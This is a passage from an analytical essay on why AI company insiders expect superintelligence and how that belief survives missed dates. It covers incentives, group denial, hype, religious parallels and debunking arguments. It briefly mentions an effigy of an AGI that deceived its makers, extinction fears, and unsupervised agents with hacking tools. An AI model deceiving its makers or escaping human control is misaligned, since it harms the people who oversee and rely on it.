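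Less is publicly known about what staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind own. Sun reports that in 2025 OpenAI removed a cap that had limited investors' and employees' returns to 100 times their initial investment.

Money can distort forecasts even when people try to be accurate. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes an experiment in which Guy Mayraz made some people buyers and others sellers at a future price, then paid them to predict it accurately. Their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain. This can't be a selection effect, because Mayraz assigned the roles.

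But Anthropic employees who own shares can get rich without superintelligence, for example if AI learns to do office work well and then stops improving. Their shares give them a strong reason to hope for popular products and a weaker one to hope for superintelligence.

Wealth also can't explain why people believed in superintelligence before there was any money in it. Jasmine Sun, the journalist who wrote the Times essay, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that DeepMind nearly ran out of cash in its early days because investors wouldn't back scientists who had no product and insisted they could build superintelligence. People who join now are in a different position because there is money to be made. Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money before mission, and Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according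 to Fore, in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, though candidates can easily guess the right answer.

### When denial is contagious

Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, asked when one person's refusal to face bad news makes others refuse too. In his model, a group works on a joint project, and each member chooses whether to make an effort (1) or not (0). Each member's payoff is

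θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

θ is the value of the project, and α is how much of a member's payoff depends on their own effort. When α is small, the payoff depends mostly on their colleagues' effort.

Everyone then receives the same news about whether the project is good or bad. If it is bad, each person can face the news or ignore it, for example by explaining it away, and then decides whether to work. Ignoring it lets people feel hope instead of dread while they wait for the outcome, but it also leads them to put effort into a bad plan. In the model, the value of this feeling equals s times the payoff they expect.

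Suppose a project has an 80% chance of being good. Let θ be 1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, so work on a bad project does harm. Let α be 0.2, the cost of effort 0.1 and s 0.25. An employee called Erin receives bad news about the project and must decide what to do with it.

If her colleagues face the news, they stop working. If Erin faces it too, she also stops working and her total is 0. If she ignores it, her effort takes 0.1 off her total and the harm she does herself takes off another 0.2. She expects a payoff of 1, so her hope adds 0.25. Her total is then −0.05, so she does better to face the news.

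If her colleagues ignore the news, they carry on and do her 0.8 of harm whatever she decides. If she faces the news, she also dreads this harm, which lowers her payoff by another 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, for a total of −1.00. If she ignores it and works too, she loses 0.1 to effort and suffers the full harm of 1, but she has hope. She knows that she tends to ignore bad news, so she is only 80% confident that the project is good. She therefore expects a payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and her hope is worth 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which brings her total to −0.95.

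| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues ignore the news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erin faces it | 0 | −1.00 |
| Erin ignores it | −0.05 | −0.95 |

So Erin does best to copy her colleagues in either case. Whether everyone at a company faces bad news or everyone ignores it, they will continue to do so, although the staff end up much worse off if everyone ignores it. If Erin worked alone and bore all the harm herself, ignoring the news would leave her at −0.85, so she would face it.

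Denial becomes contagious when people who carry on with a bad project hurt their colleagues, who then have more to dread. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The effect reverses if carrying on still does some good, as when a sports team keeps trying in a match it will probably lose, because the bad news is then less bad and easier to face.

Contagion alone doesn't guarantee that both habits can last. If q is the chance that the project is good, there are values of s for which both are stable only when

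(1 − q) × (θ if good − θ if bad) < (1 − α) × (−θ if bad)

The left side is the basic temptation to believe that the project is good, and the right side is the harm colleagues can do by carrying on. In Erin's company these are 0.4 and 0.8, so the condition holds. Even then, both habits are stable only if s is between about 0.21 and 0.30. Everyone faces the news if s is lower than that, and everyone ignores the news if s is higher.

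The same reasoning explains why denial passes from leaders to subordinates. If Erin's 0.8 depends on one executive instead of many colleagues, the table stays the same. But the executive's future hardly depends on what Erin believes, so the influence runs mostly downwards. Erin has seen the same bad news as the executive, and his refusal to face it makes facing it more painful for her. This differs from an information cascade because she learns nothing from his confidence.

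If AI models stopped improving and a company's executives then signed contracts for still more data centres, employees with savings in the company's shares would have more to lose, and so a stronger motive to believe the stall was temporary. The model of denial predicts less of it where people can easily leave or sell, so Anthropic's listing should reduce denial once staff are free to sell. But Enron's employees, who had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, could have sold at almost any point before the company collapsed, and most never did.

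Finance offers some evidence that insiders can fool themselves. Research that Bénabou cites found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were betting their own money, so they probably weren't just deceiving their customers. But Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and the model can't show that it happens at any AI company.

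### What researchers say off the record

Sun worked in the technology industry before she became a journalist, and many of her friends work in AI. For a personal project, she talked off the record with researchers at frontier developers, some of them friends and others strangers, for about an hour each. For the Times essay, she also interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists, as she writes in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026).

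She asked the researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old American who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years.

When she asked why they were building the technology anyway, the most common answer was abundance. They hoped that AI would cure all diseases, make goods very cheap and let people live in leisure. Many also believed that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did, which made it easy to think that they might as well make it safer and own some of it.

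The wish to own some of it comes partly from fear of the "permanent underclass". According to this theory, people have only a few years to build wealth before machines replace human labour, and after that everyone stays in the class they are in. Some young workers told Sun they had sought jobs at AI companies specifically for this reason. A friend of Sun's, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said about half of her cohort were finishing early to work at the companies. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that people may find it distasteful to earn money from technology that may kill everyone, but they feel there won't be many chances to make money in the future.

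Fear of falling into an underclass is more likely to make people apply for jobs at AI companies than to make them believe in superintelligence, because the applicants already expect AI to replace them. The fear may help preserve the belief afterwards, since someone who left a doctorate early to escape that fate would feel foolish if ordinary careers turned out to be fine.

A few people didn't mind if humans lost control. One man at a conference workshop told Sun he worried, "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", meaning humans. Another influential figure was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun found this disturbing but doesn't think it is common inside the companies.

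She also warns against taking all of this literally, because the permanent underclass is "an edgy joke" in many ways and most people who mention it don't fully believe in it. She takes it seriously because it affects where people choose to work. Because the interviews were off the record and many subjects were her acquaintances, outsiders can't check how typical the answers were.

One of Sun's observations counts against the theory that insiders exaggerate to impress the public. Her sources were more worried about jobs in private, and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". In an interview in Truex, *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, she adds that Altman and Amodei softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares, and infers that they had believed the warnings. But the softening has other possible explanations. Sun also told 80,000 Hours that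 the companies spent their first years addressing investors and researchers, and that an executive might pretend to care about safety to recruit people. An executive who says whatever suits the audience would also have changed his message once the audience became the general public. The private remarks of ordinary researchers are better evidence, because those researchers had little to gain by alarming her.

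Sun thinks insiders are sincere but may be wrong, because they generalise from programming. Most of the context a programmer needs is on the computer, there is a huge amount of code to learn from, and it's easy to test whether the result works. Few other jobs are like this. Her argument is a good reason to doubt what AI engineers say about the future of nursing or sales, but a weaker reason to doubt what they say about automating AI research, much of which is programming.

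### Believing something frightening

Wishful thinking explains why someone might expect to be rich or to live for ever, but it doesn't obviously explain why insiders like Hubinger fear that AI will kill everyone. Bénabou's model makes this fear more puzzling. Colleagues who continue a project that could kill everyone are doing each other the greatest possible harm, so the model can predict that they will ignore the danger together, but many of them talk about it in public.

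One explanation is that the belief makes believers feel important. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport applies this explanation to the online communities that had worried about rogue AI for years before ChatGPT. He argues that after ChatGPT's release they went from asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived to asking what would happen *when* it did, and came to see themselves as potential saviours. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he suggests, as a guess, that many people at AI companies similarly see themselves as prophets.

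The desire to matter could explain why someone prefers a large danger to a small one. It also fits insiders' estimates, such as Amodei's 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Anthropic's safety work would be unnecessary if the chance were zero and nearly hopeless if it were 99%, so a person's efforts matter most somewhere in between. But honest people who are very unsure also give numbers in between. The timing is just as ambiguous, because ChatGPT was evidence of what AI could do as well as an opportunity to feel vindicated.

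Another explanation is that the belief justifies helping to build superintelligence, though this explains the belief that it is inevitable much better than the belief that it is dangerous. If someone will build it anyway, a conscientious person can take a very well-paid job building it despite the danger. But someone who only wanted a clear conscience would do better to believe that AI is harmless or that superintelligence is a fantasy, because then they would have nothing to justify.

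Insiders may also believe in the danger because the evidence and arguments persuaded them. Kunda notes that strong arguments often force people to accept conclusions they dislike. Other things being equal, an unwelcome belief is more likely to rest on reasons than a welcome one, though those reasons may still be bad. Newport, for example, argues that the real danger comes from agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safeguards, and that companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue. He is right that most customers don't need an AI that can hack, but the ability to work for hours without supervision is a large part of what companies sell. Sun describes engineers who leave several agents working overnight.

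The belief also offers hope as well as fear. Many insiders who fear extinction think AI is more likely to cure diseases and make everyone rich. After giving his estimate, Amodei pointed out that it left a 75 to 90% chance that "everything goes fine!" A person who longs for those cures has a motive to believe that AI will become extremely powerful. To make that belief credible, they may have to admit that anything so powerful could also be dangerous. Wishful thinking might therefore have produced the belief in AI's power even among people who fear it.

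If so, insiders should be too optimistic about how the technology will turn out. Researchers could test this by comparing how likely a catastrophe seems to insiders and to outsiders who expect equally capable AI by the same date. Wishful insiders would give lower estimates. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that insiders do underestimate the danger. It contrasts Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% with bridges, which engineers generally design to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. The comparison shows that the companies tolerate far more risk than bridge engineers do, but not that their estimate is too low.

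Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that some people who talk about extinction don't fully believe in it. These people discuss the possibility that AI will kill everyone as they might discuss a film, showing no horror and making no urgent effort to prevent it. They may accept the argument without really expecting to die. This is plausible for some executives, but tone is weak evidence, because people who have worked with a danger for years often discuss it calmly.

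Evidence and argument best explain why insiders think AI is dangerous, although the arguments persuaded many of them before they joined an AI company. Motives have more influence on the comforting beliefs that accompany this view, especially that superintelligence is inevitable and that one's own company is the right one to build it.

### "If I don't build it, someone worse will"

Those comforting beliefs are the main premises of an argument that many insiders give for their work:

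1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whether or not I help.
2. If my company doesn't build it first, a less careful one probably will.
3. My work makes my company more likely to be first, or makes its AI safer.
4. My work doesn't add more danger than it removes, for example by speeding up the race.
5. So the world is safer if I take the job.

The first premise is nearly true of any one engineer, because OpenAI would hardly notice if she turned down a job there. It is much less true of a thousand engineers together, or of a whole company. Each company that promises to continue until the others stop also helps make the premise true for everyone else.

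The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy, rely almost entirely on this premise. They wrote that the only real choice is to hasten the revolution or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence", according to Sun. Musk argued similarly in June 2025, saying that AI was happening with or without him and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Neither statement includes the second premise. If the result will be the same whoever builds it, taking part does neither harm nor good, and the argument justifies only enjoying the work and the money.

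If the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each accept the second premise, that their own company is the most careful, at least two of the three groups are wrong. Belief in the premise has also led people to found competitors. Musk fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who was untroubled by the idea of machines replacing humanity, and then helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Several people who thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough left to found Anthropic. Still, companies do differ. Sun points out that Anthropic has refused to sell to Chinese companies, although it could have made money by doing so, and a company without a leading model wouldn't have that choice.

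The third premise conflicts with the first. If an engineer is so easy to replace that refusing the job wouldn't slow the work, taking it probably won't make the work much safer. The premises can both be true if she is unusually good at something the company would otherwise neglect. The argument is therefore stronger for a safety researcher with rare skills than for one of many people who make models more capable.

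The fourth premise matters most for a whole company. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 20% if a careless one does. If a careful company joins a race between careless ones and has a 25% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

But the careful company's entry also intensifies the race. If this adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the world would have been safer without the company. Nobody knows the real numbers, so people who want to join can easily choose ones that justify joining.

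Yudkowsky and Soares object that researchers who now say China would otherwise win didn't say so when OpenAI began. They add that anyone who truly dreaded both outcomes would at least suggest a treaty. The first objection suggests that competition with China wasn't the original motive, but a reason can still be good even if someone thinks of it late. The second objection was fairer in 2025, before more than a thousand employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", although that letter didn't call for a treaty either.

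None of this requires an insider to fool herself. As the same supplement points out, a researcher may think that AI will probably kill everyone, that her own choice barely affects the odds, and that she may as well have the salary. Yudkowsky and Soares think this cynical account is overdone, but in it her motives explain why she takes the job, not what she believes.

### Motives for disbelief

People also have many motives to disbelieve, even inside the companies, and the most obvious is to avoid guilt. An engineer who decides that superintelligence is decades away, or that AI will always be just a tool, no longer has to wonder whether she is helping to end the world. Disbelief would relieve the "existential vertigo" that Sun describes among Anthropic's employees.

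People can also have reputational reasons to disbelieve. "Doomer" is among the lowest-status labels in Silicon Valley, Sun says, particularly among investors and start-up founders, who see technological progress as the source of nearly everything good. The label does less damage inside frontier developers, where many people share doomers' fears. In journalism and policy, people who take extinction seriously can look as if they have fallen for the companies' marketing. Sun's editors almost always ask whether a claim about what AI can do is just marketing.

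In *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, May argues that AI threatens to make the skills of writers, artists and academics less valuable and lower their status, and that anxiety and anger lead them to use any available argument against it. He calls this classic motivated reasoning.

A wish for an ordinary life may be the most common motive. A person who has spent twenty years learning a profession, is paying off a house and hopes to see their children grow up has strong reasons to want the next thirty years to resemble the last thirty. AI researchers also have careers to lose. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that it might be feasible to keep paying people "long after they are no longer providing economic value", and that Anthropic was considering arrangements for its own employees.

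## How the belief survives uncertainty and missed dates

Motives may explain why someone starts to expect superintelligence, but they may not explain why the expectation survives after a forecast date passes. It can survive because it attracts money and people who make it partly come true, or because it is too vague to disprove. Outsiders can easily confuse these two cases because the believers carry on in both.

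### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

In his 1993 thesis *Promising Technology*, the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology can turn into an obligation:

1. Researchers or a company promise that a technology will do something.
2. The promise attracts money and staff.
3. Suppliers, customers and rivals start to plan on it.
4. The promise becomes a requirement, so anyone who falls short has failed and competitors have to match whoever succeeds.
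5. Everyone works to meet the requirement, which makes the promise more likely to come true.

This became a central idea in the sociology of expectations, a field Mads Borup and colleagues surveyed in 2006. Barkett points out in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) that promises bring in legitimacy as well as investment and talent.

The standard example is Moore's law, which Moore himself came to call a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted this would continue for another ten. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. No law of nature required either pace, but software companies planned for chips that didn't exist yet. From the 1990s, chip-makers also published shared roadmaps to tell equipment suppliers what the industry would need and when. A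 chip-maker that fell behind the schedule risked losing its customers.

Shane Legg recalled "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences" when DeepMind began in 2010, according to *Are you feeling it?*, Will Douglas Heaven's October 2025 essay in MIT Technology Review. Even so, the promise of general intelligence attracted Peter Thiel, whose early money helped the company last until Google bought it. By 2020 Legg was saying that the idea was "coming in from the cold".

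Predictions of disaster can attract resources too. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, partly by getting "many of us interested". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

Progress on a technology can be evidence that it is feasible, even if promises about the technology raised the money for that progress. Suppose a technology is as likely to be feasible as not. Investors fund it 60% of the time if it is feasible and 50% of the time if it isn't, because they can hardly tell the difference. Their funding should therefore raise the chance that it is feasible only from 50% to 55%. Now suppose the project reaches a difficult milestone, which funded projects do 80% of the time if the technology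 is feasible and 10% of the time if it isn't. The chance that it is feasible rises to 91%. The money helped the project reach the milestone, but it would have helped much less if the technology couldn't work. Theranos, for example, raised more than $700 million on the promise of running hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood, but its machines never did this reliably.

When a self-fulfilling promise is kept, that shows the goal was possible, but not that whoever made the promise had unusual foresight. If every chip-maker plans its work around doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, their success proves only that they could meet the schedule.

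The milestone must also be one that the project would probably miss if the promise were false. An AI that writes good emails is a weak test of superintelligence, because developers could probably build one whether or not superintelligence is possible. Promises also divert money from the alternatives. LLMs work better than rival designs, but they have also received far more investment, so their better performance is weaker evidence that they are the best route than it would be if all the designs had received equal funding.

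### Deep hype

Ordinary hype fades within a few years, when the product arrives and disappoints people. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that hype about AGI lasts longer. In this "deep hype", people promise to transform civilisation, but when and how they will do so is too uncertain for anyone to check the promise now. The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, international politics, human survival and ethics.

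Because the term "AGI" is vague, a company that promises it can change what it is building without admitting that anything went wrong. A new kind of insulin that didn't work, by contrast, would be a visible failure. OpenAI has used very different definitions of AGI. Its charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement with Microsoft used a test of $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. The profit test is easy to check, but an ordinary chatbot could pass it if it earned enough from advertising.

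The evidence about dates is weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the timelines as shifting and cites several forecasts, including Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, Amodei's suggestion that it could come as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis's forecast of 2030. Disagreement among three people doesn't show that any of them moved a date. In 2023, Legg was still giving 2028. That date is close enough to check soon, although a single outcome can't prove a 50% forecast wrong.

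The paper also treats AGI as not technically feasible. It cites several researchers who argue that today's methods can't produce AGI, but also others who think LLMs already are AGI. This disagreement shows only that feasibility is in doubt. The assumption matters because it decides in advance whether progress in generative AI is evidence that AGI is possible. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that each visible success in generative AI makes the promise of AGI more credible, even though the two are unrelated.

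A success in one area of AI can lend undeserved credibility to predictions of AGI. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, anyone who concluded that general intelligence was near was mistaken, because searching millions of positions a second was little help with language or vision. But when AI does a growing share of AI research, that success bears directly on whether AI could do all of it. If every success short of AGI counts as borrowed credibility, nothing that happens before AGI arrives could count against the theory of deep hype, and the theory would be open to its own criticism of the companies' promises.

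### The authority to describe the future

Scholars of technology use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of a desirable future that many people share and institutions promote in public. Barkett applies it to two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds the same four moves in both:

- **Self-exemption:** The writer disowns the role of prophet and then takes it. Amodei criticises leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the defeat of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
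- **Teleological naturalization:** The writer presents business decisions as a stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age", and reduces decades of disputed research and investment to "deep learning worked".
- **Qualified acknowledgment:** The writer admits a risk and immediately explains why people will overcome it.
- **Implicit indispensability:** The writer doesn't mention competitors, revenue or investors, but describes a future that depends on work his company does.

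The second move could help a belief survive a missed date, because readers who see AGI as the next stage of history will treat a late arrival as only a delay. But Barkett studied the texts, not their readers, so the paper can't show that anyone reacts this way.

The third move fits Altman better than Amodei. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including slow experiments and the laws of physics, and then guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Without those limits he would presumably have predicted far more than this roughly tenfold speed-up, so his concessions narrow the forecast. However, he weakens them by adding that he is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period.

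Because two rivals with different cultures both wrote this way, Barkett concludes that a company in their position is partly compelled to. Two essays are thin evidence, and they aren't independent, since Amodei worked at OpenAI for years before he co-founded Anthropic. Barkett concedes that imitation may explain some of the resemblance. A better test would compare what the same person wrote before and after they started running a frontier developer. Altman's 2024 essay is much more cheerful than the warning he posted in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. That fits the theory, but he may simply have become more hopeful.

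### A promise that is partly kept

In January 2025 Altman predicted that AI agents would soon join the workforce. He was partly right. By mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, but few other occupations had changed as much as programming.

According to the deep hype account, success in programming makes the unkept part of the promise more believable, and companies can keep raising money on it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* deliberately sets aside whether forecasts are accurate, so it could examine only how Altman describes the result, for instance as another step along a path that was always there. Both are useful for understanding what a company might do with a partial success, but they don't help an investor or a voter decide how much to believe the next promise.

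Van Lente's account is better because it covers what happens when people try to meet the requirement. Moore's forecast also came partly true. Chips roughly doubled in complexity every year for a decade, and then he predicted a slower pace because engineers were running out of clever ways to fit more components onto the same area. His new forecast was as easy to check as the old one. People who revise a promise this way deserve credit for the part that came true. Belsunces Gonçalves describes a different response, in which someone replaces a missed date with a vaguer claim.

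### Comparisons with religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec resemble ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, believers feel alienated from the present world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and expect to live there in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body is a computer that runs a copy of the person's mind.

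The wish to defeat death can be personal. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares only its title with Amodei's essay, recounts how Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack at 57 and how Kurzweil became certain that technology would bring his father back. In a book reviewed by Lawfare, the science writer Adam Becker finds a similar hope of salvation in a wider circle of technologists. He argues that they are confident technology can cure all ills and give people an "immortal future in space".

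Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members, a dream of utopia and roots in twentieth-century eugenics. In its outline of TESCREAL, Globaia quotes Ben Goertzel's 2010 prediction of "future magic" far beyond present understanding.

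The resemblance extends to rituals. Ilya Sutskever is said to have led OpenAI staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes a company retreat at which he burned a wooden effigy representing an AGI that had seemed to share human values but turned out to be deceiving its makers.

Like apocalyptic believers, many insiders expect a total transformation soon, hope it will end disease and poverty, and think they have a special part in it. But in most apocalyptic beliefs the faithful are saved, while insiders who fear extinction expect to die with everyone else. Religious believers also often think that God has fixed the outcome, whereas the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" thought that governments could change it. Another difference is that AI companies sell products that work, which religious prophets don't need to do.

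Not everyone at the companies holds the whole set of beliefs. Hassabis talks about colonising the galaxy, but Amodei avoids such "sci-fi baggage". People in the TESCREAL family also disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and Goertzel opposes regulating AI. The label therefore gives some indication of where the ideas came from, but it doesn't predict whether a person wants to build AGI or stop it.

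### Comparisons with conspiracy theories

MIT Technology Review's essay calls AGI "a lot like a conspiracy theory." It argues that both are flexible enough to survive when events don't go as planned, promise a better future to those who uncover a hidden truth, and offer salvation from the horrors of the world.

The belief is flexible, for the reasons Belsunces Gonçalves gives. It is more doubtful that it involves a hidden truth. Heaven writes that believers seem to know something he doesn't, and that nobody has ever been able to tell him what it is. Insiders do sometimes know what unreleased models can do, but outsiders can usually test those models within months. The hope of salvation is as much a feature of religions as of conspiracy theories.

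Belief in AGI lacks the defining feature of a conspiracy theory, a secret group that controls events. Heaven admits that the comparison is imperfect, and suggests near the end that the companies might be the puppet masters. But that would be a conspiracy theory about the believers in AGI, not one they hold.

The essay's most extreme comparison is with People Unlimited, an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others decided that every death was a kind of suicide, so no death could count against their belief. Heaven sees something similar in the summer of 2025, when many people who expected AGI moved their predicted dates back after GPT-5 disappointed them.

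Moving a date back is often the right response, however. What matters is whether confidence falls as well. Let E be the probability someone gives to AGI ever arriving and D the probability they give to its arriving by a certain date. If the date passes without AGI, the probability that it will ever arrive should become

(E − D) / (1 − D)

Suppose Frank gives AGI a 90% chance of ever arriving and a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If 2030 ends without it, he should lower the 90% to 80%. If he had given only a 10% chance by 2030, he should lower the 90% to just 89%, because he hadn't expected AGI by then. Someone who was very sure of a date, but postpones it without becoming less confident that AGI will arrive, is ignoring evidence unless other news raised the chance of AGI enough to make up for the missed date.

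MIT Technology Review doesn't report whether the people who postponed AGI after GPT-5 also became less confident that it would ever arrive. Believers should also move their dates earlier after good news. Those who only ever postpone them are learning that they were too optimistic, but very slowly.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

The best-known study of a missed date is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. According to the book, when neither the saucer nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.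 The most committed members believed her and began trying to convert others, which they had hardly done before.

Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has done. A man who has lost his job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by admitting his mistake, or by finding an excuse and persuading others to agree with it. Festinger expected the second response only under five conditions. The believers must be deeply convinced, have done something for the belief that is hard to undo, and have other believers to support them. The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute, and the believers must recognise that this has happened.

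Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had tried to recruit people all along. According to the book, none of the more than fifty editors who received an August 1954 letter about the flood seems to have printed it, but a magazine published it that September. The book also treats similar events differently depending on their date. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots, and the book presents this as part of a period of little recruitment. It uses her hour and a half with an air force sergeant on 18 December to illustrate how hard the group was recruiting.

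The researchers also helped produce what they reported. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked her first excuse and walked out, which left her in despair. After he came back and said his doubts had gone, she began writing the message about the cancelled flood. Researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

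Afterwards the group dissolved. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, in which Kelly found no defence of the prophecy. Festinger's accounts also conflict. According to the 1956 book, only 8 of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan were heavily committed, but a year later he wrote that the group's 25 to 30 members "believed completely".

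Kelly's case against the book is strong but slightly overstated. Martin's closest followers were Charles and Lillian Laughead, and Charles suggested afterwards that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly counts this as backing down, but it is also the kind of excuse that Festinger's theory predicts. The Laugheads never formally recanted, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer that a different psychic had promised. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the failure, and that the book's flaws do less damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance than Kelly thinks. That idea also rests on decades of laboratory experiments, which have to be assessed separately.

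*Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, draws the ironic conclusion that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail and then campaigned successfully for their theory. But their failure was less visible than the absence of a flood in Chicago, because they could keep their notes private.

### What failure does to a group

Other researchers looked for the effect Festinger described and mostly failed to find it. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not start recruiting after the apocalypse it predicted did not happen. A Baha'i group studied in 1983 lost members and enthusiasm. Missed dates also reduced recruitment by Jehovah's Witnesses.

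Scholars of religion have nevertheless often held that groups survive such failures. Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), argued that times of testing tend to strengthen them. Kelly replies that two of Melton's five examples fell apart immediately, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. In a second article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that scholars overestimate survival because groups that vanish leave less to study. In the published cases, groups most often die out. Groups do better if their prophecy rests on an authority that many other people accept, such as the Bible, than if it rests on one person's revelations.

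A failing group can also look more fervent than it is. Suppose five members are 90% sure of a prophecy and five are 50% sure. The date passes, everyone becomes ten percentage points less sure, and the five doubters leave. The group's average confidence has risen from 70% to 80%, although all ten people have lost confidence. Yudkowsky called this "evaporative cooling" in an essay that relied partly on *When Prophecy Fails*, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the book. Some of Martin's followers did leave early, including one who went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back.

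People usually abandon a specific prediction soon after it fails, and the group often breaks up too, but the wider outlook survives if many other people share it. Martin's followers gave up the flood prediction, but several still believed in the aliens. Similarly, governments cut AI funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s after researchers had promised too much, but the hope of general intelligence survived. Legg told MIT Technology Review that by the early 2000s, talking about it put a person "on the lunatic fringe".

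The AI companies of 2026 are not much like Martin's group. Martin predicted a flood on a particular day and gave several times for the saucers to arrive, and none of these predictions came true. AI companies and their staff have made hundreds of predictions, many of which came true early, so most of their continued belief needs no special explanation. But these successes can lead people to trust the same forecasters on questions where their record is no guide. A researcher who correctly predicted that models would write working software has earned some trust in their predictions about next year's models, but much less in their predictions about what a mind far beyond any human's could do.

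A missed date would also be less likely to break up an AI company than a cult. If 2030 passed without superintelligence, OpenAI would still have hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, and its engineers would still have jobs whether or not they believed superintelligence was coming. The company's survival would therefore be very weak evidence about whether its staff had changed their minds.

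## Whether explaining a belief counts against it

Hiring, copying, money, pride and vague promises help explain why people at AI companies expect superintelligence, and all of them could produce that expectation just as well if superintelligence were a fantasy. This proves less than many critics assume when they treat the belief as worthless. Philosophers call the critics' kind of reasoning a debunking argument.

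### The debunking argument

Applied to the companies, the argument goes like this:

1. Selection, incentives and group pressure cause insiders to believe that superintelligence is near.
2. These causes would produce the belief whether or not it was true.
3. If so, the fact that insiders believe it is no evidence that it is true.
4. So outsiders should give the belief no weight.

Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* points out that people argue this way all the time. Korman's *Debunking arguments* (2019) gives a simple example. You read a book about events on a distant planet and believe it, then learn that the author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any distant planet. You should stop believing the book, but you have learned nothing about the planet, and the book might still be true by chance.

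A successful debunking argument removes support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. Suppose a reader thought there was a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2035, and raised this to 30% after hearing how many insiders expect it. If the debunking argument works, the reader should go back to 10%, not to zero.

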